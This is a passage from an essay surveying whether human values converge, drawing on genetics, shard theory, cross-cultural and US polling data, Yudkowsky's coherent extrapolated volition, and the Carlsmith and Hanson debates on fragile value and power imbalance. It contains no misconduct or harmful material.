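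The answer is convincing about genes, but it allows people with the same genetic programmes to become lastingly different. Tooby and Cosmides themselves say that a cue may set a person's character irrevocably. A boy who learns early that passive children get hurt may be aggressive for life. If he is, his values at forty will differ from a gentle man's, even though he could have become gentle himself.

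Psychopathy is a harder case, since some psychopaths seem to feel no pity. Yudkowsky's essay allows for them as people in whom a mutation has disabled a complex mechanism. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he adds that a psychopath who would choose, if fully informed, to take a pill that cured him would still share a moral standard with the rest of us. Yudkowsky admits that some might refuse the pill.

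Calling psychopathy a breakdown preserves the claim about design, but narrows it from "all humans" to "all humans whose mechanisms work". It may also be wrong about how the trait varies. Tooby and Cosmides expect a missing mental organ to be about as rare as a missing pancreas. But one commenter pointed out that perhaps 2% of people cannot recognise faces, and suspected that there were several grades of ability between them and everyone else. If pity varies similarly, psychopaths are at the bottom of a scale that includes everybody, and there is no obvious point on it at which people's values stop counting as human.

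### Values passed on by culture

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether its principle also applied to ideas, given how many strange groups there are. The reply in the comments was that it does not, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artefact at once. This is a large concession, because culture can keep elaborate, interlocking systems of value in some people and not in others for centuries. Sexual reproduction keeps complex genetic packages from surviving in only part of a population, but nothing similar happens to a monastery's rule. A novice learns the vows, the hours of prayer and the reasons for them together, while his brother on the farm learns none of it.

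How much this matters depends on how much people learn their values from one another. At one extreme, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that values are mainly concepts people pick up through language, which simpler reward signals help tie to behaviour. Its author warns that the essay goes well beyond what the science has established. If it is roughly right, people acquire most of the content of their values in a way that the genetic argument does not cover.

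### Shard theory

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a middle position called shard theory. They think the genome supplies fairly crude reward circuits, for things like sugar or a friendly face, and that most of the brain's other circuits start out largely random and learn from experience. When a baby tastes juice, its reward circuits fire, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before, such as reaching for the pouch. After many repetitions the baby has a "shard", a learned influence on its decisions that becomes active when juice seems available and favours plans that lead to juice. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so a person becomes more inclined to tell jokes or spend time with the friend, and eventually values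 the friendship.

The theory predicts that people's values will both overlap and vary. Since nearly everyone has similar reward circuits and grows up among people, nearly everyone should come to value food, comfort and company. The particular things they value should vary with experience, so someone who grew up with a much-loved dog will want dogs in the world, and someone who was bitten may not. The theory also predicts variation within a person, because different shards become active in different situations and may favour incompatible plans.

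Pope argues that the overlap is robust. People blind from birth miss every reward that depends on sight, and much of their visual cortex serves other functions, yet they grow up with recognisably human values. This is good evidence that small differences in reward circuitry do not produce alien minds. But a pacifist and a mercenary both have recognisably human values, so this evidence is compatible with a great deal of disagreement.

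Turner and Pope also argue that the genome cannot directly install a value such as fear of death, because it cannot specify in advance where in the brain a person's concept of death will form. Critics answer that genes build hearts and spines without access to the finished organ, and that many heritable values, such as political ones, appear only in adolescence or adulthood. Defenders of shard theory reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution probably never hardwired mathematics into the brain. Genes could affect how readily a brain region learns, or how strongly a reward registers, and so make some values more likely without specifying them. This reconciles the theory with the twin studies, but it means people's values should differ even when their experiences are alike.

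*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* reviews the theory against psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, a woman who reads one book about slaughterhouses may stop eating meat both at home and in restaurants, without a separate reward or punishment in each place. If people often change in this way, their values will depend heavily on which books and arguments they encounter, and shard theory gives no estimate of how much the values of two people who began with the same reward circuits could differ as a result.

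## How far people agree: surveys and experiments

Psychologists, economists and pollsters have tried to measure how much people's values differ, since arguments about genes and learning leave that question open. Their results depend a good deal on whether they compare nations or individuals, and whether they ask about general values or particular cases.

### A shared ranking of ten values

Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire lists 56 or 57 values, such as wealth, honesty and social justice, each with a short explanation. People rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz groups the values into ten basic types according to the goal they serve.

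In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used the answers to look for a ranking of values common to all cultures. They had representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54. They averaged the ratings within each nation and then across nations. The table gives the adults' average ratings, and the students' rankings both worldwide and in the United States.

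| Type of value | Goal | Adults' rating, 13 nations | Students' rank, 54 nations | Students' rank, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one sees often | 4.72 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 2 | 4 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 3 | 7 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 5 | 6 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 6 | 5 |
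| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 4 | 2 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 | 7 | 3 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 8 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 9 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | 10 | 10 |

To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten average ratings with those of the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly. The median was about 0.9 among adults, among teachers and among students, and 83% of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.80.

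Even with correlations this high, large differences are possible. American students' values correlate 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet American students rank hedonism third and universalism seventh, while students worldwide do the reverse. The correlation stays high because nearly everyone puts benevolence near the top and tradition and power at the bottom, so the order of the values in between can vary without lowering the correlation much.

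The main exception is Africa. Teachers and students in all the black African samples rated conformity as most important and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation with the rest of the world, at 0.57. African student samples had an average correlation of 0.94 with one another, so they seem to share a ranking of their own. Poor measurement may explain some of the gap, since respondents in a few of these samples did not clearly distinguish all ten value types. But students in Fiji and the Philippines gave a similar ranking.

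None of the 13 adult samples could have shown this exception. The only African sample was of employed white people in Midrand, South Africa, and it matched the average better than any other sample, at 0.97. The adult samples are the best evidence about ordinary people rather than teachers and students, but they left out the region most likely to differ.

Schwartz and Bardi also excluded eleven items from the ten types, including "true friendship", "a spiritual life" and "meaning in life", because their meaning varied between cultures. This was reasonable, since ratings of a word can't be compared if it means different things in different places. But it means that the consensus covers values that people already understood in much the same way. The filter on the ETHICS dataset had a similar effect, since it kept only the cases that people agreed on.

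Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute the shared ranking to what societies need. A group cannot last unless its members cooperate with the people close to them, so parents everywhere teach helpfulness and loyalty early and often. Societies also need people to work and solve problems, and must allow some personal pleasure, or members will stop contributing. If this is right, people could share a ranking because their societies have similar needs, whether or not they are born with similar values.

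Benevolence, the value at the top of the list, concerns the people one sees often. As with "my child first", people can share this value exactly and still come into conflict, because they apply it to different people.

### Differences between neighbours

The correlations describe national averages, which can match even when individual answers differ widely. Suppose everyone in one country rates both pleasure and tradition at 4. In another, half the people rate pleasure at 7 and tradition at 1, and the other half do the opposite. Both countries average 4 on each value, even though people in the second disagree sharply. Researchers have to look at individual answers to find out how much people differ.

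*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared values across countries using three large datasets. These were answers to Schwartz's questionnaire from 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries, answers to a differently worded questionnaire from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data on 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. Most of the variation was between people in the same country. Conformity was the only value type that looked like a good marker of a shared national culture, which fits its unusual position in Africa.

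Researchers usually report such results as shares of variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose people's scores for valuing obedience have a variance of 100, of which 10 comes from differences between countries' averages and 90 from differences between people within a country. The expected squared difference between two randomly chosen people is twice the variance, so it is 200 for two people from anywhere in the world and 180 for two from the same country. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 14.1 and 13.4 points, so the gap is only about 5% smaller between people from the same country.

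The Global Preferences Survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and two forms of reciprocity in about 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk and colleagues, 2018) reports large differences between countries but much larger ones within them, with differences between countries accounting for roughly a tenth of the variance.

The large differences within countries are hard to reconcile with the view that all humans have the same values, or with the view that each culture has its own. A developer who built one model for Brazil and another for Japan would capture the 10 units of variation between countries but miss the 90 within them.

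The 90 units are probably an overestimate, though, because they include noise from people misreading questions or answering differently when they are tired. If 40 of the 90 units were noise, the total real variance would be 60 units, and countries would account for 17% of it.

A small share of the variance can also have large political effects. In the same example, if one country's average is one standard deviation above the average for all countries and another's is one standard deviation below, the two averages differ by about 6.3 points. The standard deviation within each country is about 9.5. If everyone with a score above the world average supports a law that requires children to care for elderly parents, and scores follow a bell curve, the law has 63% support in the first country and 37% in the second. So the two countries could have opposite laws even though most of the variation is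 within countries. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites research showing that a country's average values can also help to predict the moral attitudes of the individuals who live there.

The share can also change over time. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries. They found that countries' values had moved apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression and especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Some social scientists had expected the opposite, that countries would converge on the values of Western democracies as they modernised. Neighbouring countries did become more alike. Fischer and Schwartz published their results in 2011, so they may understate today's differences between countries on these questions.

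### Cooperation, sacrifice and sharing

Some researchers use questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Others study the rules that societies teach, or what people do when they face a choice.

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' records. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. It found 962 passages in which people judged such behaviour morally, and the judgment was favourable in 961. The exception came from a Micronesian island where people approved of stealing openly, as a show of dominance. *Moral Universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies, using software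 that counts morally relevant words, and again found most of the seven rules in most societies.

A developer could therefore be fairly confident that no society will object if a machine treats loyalty or bravery as generally good. But an ethnographer who writes that a people admire bravery is describing the group, and may not mention members who disagree. The seven rules can also conflict. A manager who gives her nephew a job helps a relative but treats the other applicants unfairly, and societies that accept both rules may still disagree about whether she did wrong.

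*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) studied how people's judgments vary by making them choose whom a driverless car should spare. It analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest overall preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Researchers have also built systems on the experiment's data, though it was not designed for that purpose.

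Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains many Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America, France and some countries influenced by France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster than elsewhere.

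These clusters group national averages, so they have the problem described above. A Japanese visitor to the site might well have favoured the young more than a Colombian visitor did. The visitors also chose to take part, and those who gave details about themselves were disproportionately young, male and educated. The experiment is good evidence that people in different places weigh the same considerations differently, but not that everyone in a country weighs them alike.

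Awad and colleagues found a similar mixture in a later study, *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020). Participants judged three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In every country, people were more willing to divert a trolley onto one person than to push a person in front of it, but the share who would accept pushing varied considerably between countries. People in all 42 countries seem to find the same features of the case important, but they differ over how much those features should count.

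Experiments with real money have found larger differences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Students in rich countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian forest, and 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia and have to share each catch. Some players in two groups in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation, so a generous offer could be unwelcome.

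Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used such results in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) to criticise psychologists for generalising from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. A researcher who studies only American undergraduates may mistake a local habit, such as offering half, for human nature. The criticism applies less to Schwartz and Bardi, who had samples from 63 nations, but college students in Kampala are also a small and unusual part of their country's population.

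### One country split by party

In May 2026, Gallup and the American organisation With Honor ran a web survey of more than 3,000 US adults from Gallup's panel. In one question, people chose from a list of twelve values the three they thought the country most needs today. Gallup published the answers in October, and opinion pieces have since reported them. HotAir's *Gallup* (2026) has the national figures, RedState's *What Do Americans Value Most?* (2026) has most of the figures by party, and Koenfucius's *Aligned, but with whom?* (2026) has the Republican figure for equality.

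| Value the country most needs | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 34% | 32% | 38% | 6 points |
| Responsibility | 32% | 24% | 41% | 17 points |
| Integrity | 31% | 29% | 33% | 4 points |
| Equality | 29% | 44% | 10% | 34 points |
| Patriotism | 21% | 6% | 46% | 40 points |

The national figures for honesty and equality are only 5 points apart, but the two parties nearly agree about honesty and are divided over equality. Democrats choose equality more often than any other value, while Republicans put it eleventh out of twelve, so the national figure of 29% for equality represents neither party well.

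People's values also differ by age. HotAir quotes Gallup's finding that 47% of people aged 65 and over chose honesty, compared with 29% of those under 40. For patriotism, the figures were 32% and 12%.

Gallup's respondents could choose only three values, so a person who cared about all twelve had to leave out nine. The question was also about what the country needs, and people may leave out a value because they think there is already plenty of it. Freedom is a likely example. In a June 2026 poll that Tang (2026) reports in *Defining America at 250*, eight in ten Americans called freedom extremely important to being American, but only 25% of Gallup's respondents chose it as one of the three values the country most needs. The results therefore don't support some commentators' claim that only 6% of Democrats value patriotism.

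When pollsters let people endorse as many values as they like, the division over equality largely disappears. The research organisation More in Common (2020) found in 2018 that more than nine in ten Americans thought a commitment to freedom and equality important for being American. In a survey by the research centre NORC, described in the San Mateo Daily Journal, about nine in ten Democrats and nine in ten Republicans rated values such as fairness, compassion and personal responsibility as very or extremely important. Only about a third of each party thought the other side felt the same way.

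How much agreement a survey finds can depend on the question. In Gallup's *'Family' Top Value for Americans*, more than eight in ten people agreed that respect, family, trustworthiness and freedom were important to them. When asked for their three most important values, 49% included family, and no other value got more than 30%. Religion Unplugged's *Family, Faith And Freedom* notes that respect fell out of the top five on this second question. Both results are accurate, but a developer usually needs to know which values people put first, because a machine often has to choose between values that most people consider important, such as when respecting someone's wishes would put his health at risk.

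Political differences in the United States have also grown. Pew Research Center's *Partisan Polarization Surges in Bush, Obama Years* (2012) tracked 48 questions about political values from 1987 to 2012. The average gap between the parties rose from 10 points to 18, while the gaps by sex, race, religion and class stayed about the same. But party averages also hide differences within each party. Pew's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts Americans into nine groups with conflicting values.

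Americans largely agree that such differences are acceptable. In the May survey, according to RedState, 79% of respondents, including 84% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans, thought it more important to respect different values than for everyone to share the same ones.

### The same words applied to different cases

People may also have different actions in mind when they rate a value. Hanel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. They asked 630 students in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a value such as equality or helpfulness would matter, and what people would do in them. Typical examples differed between countries and also varied a great deal within each one.

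In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave 677 students examples and asked which value each one illustrated. The students could usually answer correctly, even when only people in another country had come up with the example. So they seem to have had much the same idea of each value, but different actions came to mind first. A student who thinks of helpfulness as carrying a neighbour's shopping and one who thinks of it as lending a cousin money might both rate it at 6. They would still disagree about whether a man who refuses to lend to his cousin is unhelpful.

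Cases also make people choose between values they can sincerely hold together, such as majority rule and the protection of minorities, while a rating scale lets them support both. Gallup and the Kettering Foundation found broad support among Americans for democratic ideals, including nonviolence and compromise. But when they asked whether laws should do what is best for the majority even if minorities suffer, 37% agreed, 32% disagreed and 31% were neutral. Responses split three ways in similar proportions on whether to bar people with radical views from running for office.

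In Gallup's annual poll on moral issues, how much people agree depends heavily on the act. In May 2026, Gallup asked 1,001 adults which of 20 things were morally acceptable. According to Christianity Daily's *Americans Becoming More Conservative on Sexual Ethics and Social Issues, Gallup Finds*, 83% accepted birth control and 7% accepted extramarital affairs. Opinion was much more evenly divided on abortion, which 49% accepted and 41% called wrong, and on doctor-assisted suicide, which 49% accepted. The Lion's *Fewer Americans accept changing genders, extramarital sex, gambling* reports that Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion.

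Some answers also changed quickly. The share of Americans who accepted having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58% in a year. That drop is probably too large to be sampling error, though many of the poll's smaller changes could be. So many people probably did not change how much they valued family or responsibility that quickly, but some may have changed their minds about what those values require of an unmarried couple.

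## Whether people would agree after reflection

Surveys record what people think now, often after a few seconds' thought and with whatever facts they know. Someone who believes that humans basically share their values can accept every disagreement the surveys find and still think people would agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Nobody can test this claim directly, because nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions. Philosophers have long argued about it, and the best-known proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do depends on it.

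### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take A but his volition is to take B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A follows his instructions without helping him.

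Fred needs to know only one more fact to choose correctly. In a harder case, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, so that volition depends on both what Fred knows and what kind of person he wishes to be.

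Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that can make one person's volition a poor guide:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way for the AI to find out more.
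- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone may be going to refuse the banana if it arrives and complain if it doesn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is today. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

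Coherence is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. Unlike a majority vote, it depends on how firm people's wishes are. Yudkowsky says 10% of humanity might counterbalance 60% if the 10% have a firm, consistent wish and the 60% have a weak, muddled one. For example, 60% of people might slightly prefer fireworks every night but also grumble about the noise, while 10% firmly want to sleep. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing the two groups, and he calls his measures ad hoc.

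He requires less agreement for the AI to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures closes off nearly all the others, so a mistake there does more harm than wrongly ruling out a narrow range. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. People may also agree more easily on what to avoid, just as five friends may each want a different restaurant but all refuse the one that gave them food poisoning.

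If people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down, but it must not guess. Yudkowsky writes that if humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense. CEV therefore tests for agreement instead of assuming it, but if the AI found none and shut down, its builders would have no goal to give it.

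Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since two hostile peoples want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. But people who love everyone can still want incompatible things for them, as when a missionary wants to convert everyone and an equally kind atheist wants everyone to give up religion.

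The test could also find agreement that depends on how the programmers set it up. If the first method of extrapolation produces no coherent result, Yudkowsky would let the AI extrapolate further or in a different order. Each extra attempt makes it more likely that some method will produce agreement by luck. He therefore allows only a small search, and suggests a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Predicting how people would develop together raises a similar problem. Two villages might agree because one persuaded the other, and might have settled on the opposite view if a different villager had spoken first.

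Agreement would not guarantee a good result either. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% could back a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since it would not hurt the people voting. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting instructions, because he expects he would get several of the rights wrong.

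Two days after drafting the proposal, Yudkowsky made its rules about coherence optional. He had come to see CEV as a temporary starting point, meant mainly to find out what humanity would want in its place. Requiring broad agreement might make a bad starting point too hard to replace. Because the rules are optional, the proposal leaves unclear how much agreement the AI would need for its most important decision.

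### The philosophical dispute

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith gave an influential defence of the view that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. On his account, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and her desires form a coherent whole that she can justify. A person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Her circumstances can include her tastes, so a wine drinker and a beer drinker may have reason to go to different bars.

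Smith's evidence is how people argue about morality. They give each other reasons, as though a correct answer existed, and over time they have reached wide agreement on questions such as slavery. He attributes many remaining disputes to failures of reasoning, such as deferring to an authority without good grounds. He accepts that he could be wrong about convergence, and that if he is, reasons of the kind he describes don't exist.

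The American philosopher Sharon Street denies that reason alone would lead people to agree. In a 2009 paper on "ideally coherent eccentrics", she discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the facts and his desires are perfectly consistent, so further reflection would not change what he wants. Street concludes that he has no reason to stop, although everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him. In her view, a person's reasons depend on the values they start with, so people with different starting values can reflect perfectly and still disagree.

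Smith could answer that Caligula's desires fail a further test of rationality, such as fitting into the most unified set of desires. He would then have to show that only one such set exists. The history of slavery is limited evidence for this, because armies and laws did much to end it, and most people alive today learned to condemn it as children.

The Caligula example is not evidence about real people. Even if Street is right, humans might converge because they happen to start from similar values, and whether they do is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's position in 2004 was compatible with Street's. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find.

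### Carlsmith's argument

If people still disagreed somewhat after reflection, this would be harmless if each of them could live with what the others wanted. But Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future can lose nearly all its worth if whoever shapes it leaves out a single thing that matters. For example, people might repeat one perfect experience forever if they never got bored, or spend their lives plugged into machines that give them pleasant illusions if they didn't care about reality.

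In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what follows if value is fragile and people's values differ. The atheism in the title is a lack of trust, which extends from nature and AI to other people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a very powerful agent optimises as hard as it can for values slightly different from a person's own, the resulting future will be almost worthless to that person.
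2. Human values differ at least slightly from person to person, even after reflection.
3. So each person should fear other humans gaining such power, much as they would fear a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

The first premise relies on an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two measures that are correlated among ordinary options may stop being correlated when someone searches a much larger range for the highest score on one of them. Among wild fruits, for example, the sweeter ones are often more nourishing, but a search of all possible substances for the sweetest would end with an artificial sweetener that has no nutritional value. Carlsmith does not think this proves the premise. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that removing boredom or consciousness is a very particular kind of "slight" change.

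For the second premise, Carlsmith points to friends who would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with life inside an experience machine. If they still held these views after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to count them as paperclip maximisers. Moral theories that agree about everyday cases can also disagree about extreme ones. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible, both approve of giving to charity. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might empty it.

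Carlsmith also applies an argument about AI to humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI's goals to change unpredictably as it resolves the conflicts among them. False beliefs lead to surprises that correct them, but nothing similar corrects bad goals. People also try to make their jumbled motives consistent, and Carlsmith asks why their reflection should be any more reliable.

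Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a person should distrust even their own future self, whose values might change after a love affair or indigestion. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, but he wants readers to see where the premises lead. He thinks that many humans with such power would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

### An illustration with two goods

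This example, which is not Carlsmith's, shows when a small difference in values does great harm. A and B both care about music (x) and gardens (y), which must share 100 units of resources. A's score is x + 0.9y, so A slightly prefers music. B's score is the square root of xy, so B gets nothing from a world that lacks either. They would often agree in everyday choices, since both welcome more music and more gardens.

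Moving a unit from gardens to music always gains A 0.1 points, so if A decides alone, A chooses (100, 0). A then scores 100 and B scores 0. B would have chosen (50, 50), which gives B the maximum of 50 and A 95, only 5 points less than A's own choice.

Now suppose A's score is the square root of x plus 0.9 times the square root of y. A still gives gardens nine-tenths of the weight of music, but each extra unit of either good now adds less than the one before. A's score is highest when y is 0.81 times x, at about (55.2, 44.8), where B scores about 49.7 out of a possible 50.

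So the first premise is too strong as stated. Whether a small difference is disastrous depends on whether the powerful person would give up all of one good for a little more of another, and whether the other person can do without the first. The contrast between the formulas is deliberately exaggerated, and they don't show which case is more common among real people.

### Replies to the argument

One could reject the second premise by holding that people's values would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The genetic argument for a shared psychology does not establish it, because the same mental machinery can produce different values. Convergence would also have to be almost exact if value is as fragile as the first premise implies. Someone who thinks rough agreement would be enough is therefore disputing the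 first premise.

Values might also saturate. Once a billionaire has all the food, houses and status she can enjoy, she may spend the rest of her money on other people. The square roots in the illustration are a mild form of this, because A's desire for more music weakens as A gets more. Carlsmith replies that saturation is another convenient hypothesis, and that if it would make powerful humans safe, engineers might be able to build AIs whose values saturate too. The values that take over may also be ones that never saturate, such as those of a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and could always use another galaxy to create more.

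Others point out that ordinary conflicts are mild. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care somewhat about what others want. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if sharing the world with people who have different values were bad for us, population growth would be bad for us too, because each birth reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people rather than 8 billion.

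Carlsmith's argument, however, is about what happens when one person is in charge of everything, and population growth does not cause that. He suggests that much of the danger comes from the imbalance of power, and the two-goods illustration supports him. If A controls 90 units and B controls 10, A spends everything on music and B spends everything on gardens. The result is (90, 10), which gives A 99 points and B 30. With a tenth of the resources, B gets 60% of the best possible score, although neither has changed their values.

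Selfish people can also cooperate. If everyone cared only about having enough to eat themselves, they would want different outcomes, yet could still agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. A baker who doesn't care about his customers still sells them bread because he wants their money. But trade only works if each side has something the other wants. When A controls all 100 units, B has nothing to offer. Carlsmith accepts that a group with nothing to trade and no way to defend itself would probably do badly among powerful agents who were indifferent to it, even if no single agent was in charge.

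In his next essay, on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that human values include values about how to treat people who want different things. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their garages. By ordinary liberal standards, their neighbours have no more reason to complain about them than about stamp collectors or Mormons. Carlsmith's nice people also give some weight to what others want for its own sake. Even a little weight can help others a lot. If A in the first version of the illustration also counted a tenth of B's score as a benefit, A would choose about (85, 15), giving up only 1.5 points while raising B's score from 0 to about 35.

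Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that others will kill or rob us from the fear that they will lawfully acquire most of the world's resources and waste them. Tolerance deals much better with the first fear. If the sect peacefully came to own most of the reachable universe and turned it into paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but he does not think it would justify the kind of force that people may use against murderers and invaders.

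People would still have to agree on the limits of tolerance. Liberals do not let parents torture their children at home, for instance, and Carlsmith says that drawing such lines requires specific human values. In his discussion of CEV, Yudkowsky suggests that an infant's volition, extrapolated by itself, might not lead to a human adult. A strict libertarian might let the infant follow it, while most people would intervene, and Yudkowsky admits that the majority could be wrong.

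People may also disagree about whose wishes the AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky includes all living humans and nobody else. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs whose interests mattered morally already lived among us, they should plausibly count too. If having different values from ours were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans.

### Hanson's case for law over shared values

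The economist Robin Hanson thinks the debate pays too much attention to values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine that they must emigrate. They would look for a country with friends, demand for their skills, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence, and few would choose by looking up its answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson recommends treating future robots the same way, and caring mainly about whether humans and robots can accept the same law.

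In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that similar values can make conflict worse. Someone who loves sea views may lose hers if rich newcomers love them too, but not if the newcomers prefer mountains. The two parents who both put "my child first" compete in the same way when only one school place is left. Even complete agreement after reflection would not guarantee peace if people's shared values led them to want the same scarce things.

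The forum post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* accepts Hanson's point about values that refer to the person who holds them. If two strangers each want pleasure for themselves, it makes little difference to the first if the second starts wanting croquet instead. But the post argues that a powerful AI that wanted what was good for us would be far better than one we had to trade with.

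Law also depends partly on values. Hanson acknowledges that immigrants could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. And a law is of little use if those with the power to break it no longer want to keep it. Carlsmith makes this objection in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, doubting that legal incentives would still protect humans if AIs had most of the hard power.

Carlsmith's essay also examines Hanson's claim that people who fear AIs more than future humans are "othering" the AIs, treating them as alien because they belong to a different group. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change rather than reflection. He expects this to continue, so future humans may also have values very different from ours.

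If Hanson is right about the past, moral change is poor evidence for convergence. The ancient Greeks might reject our values even after hearing all our reasons. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be, and mentions the traditional hope that Aristotle, given a proper explanation, would see that slavery is wrong. Carlsmith also objects that if the values of future humans would appal us even on full reflection, we seem to have a reason to influence those values, and it is unclear why we should accept the change calmly. Still, he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what later generations care about.

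### Starting from disagreement

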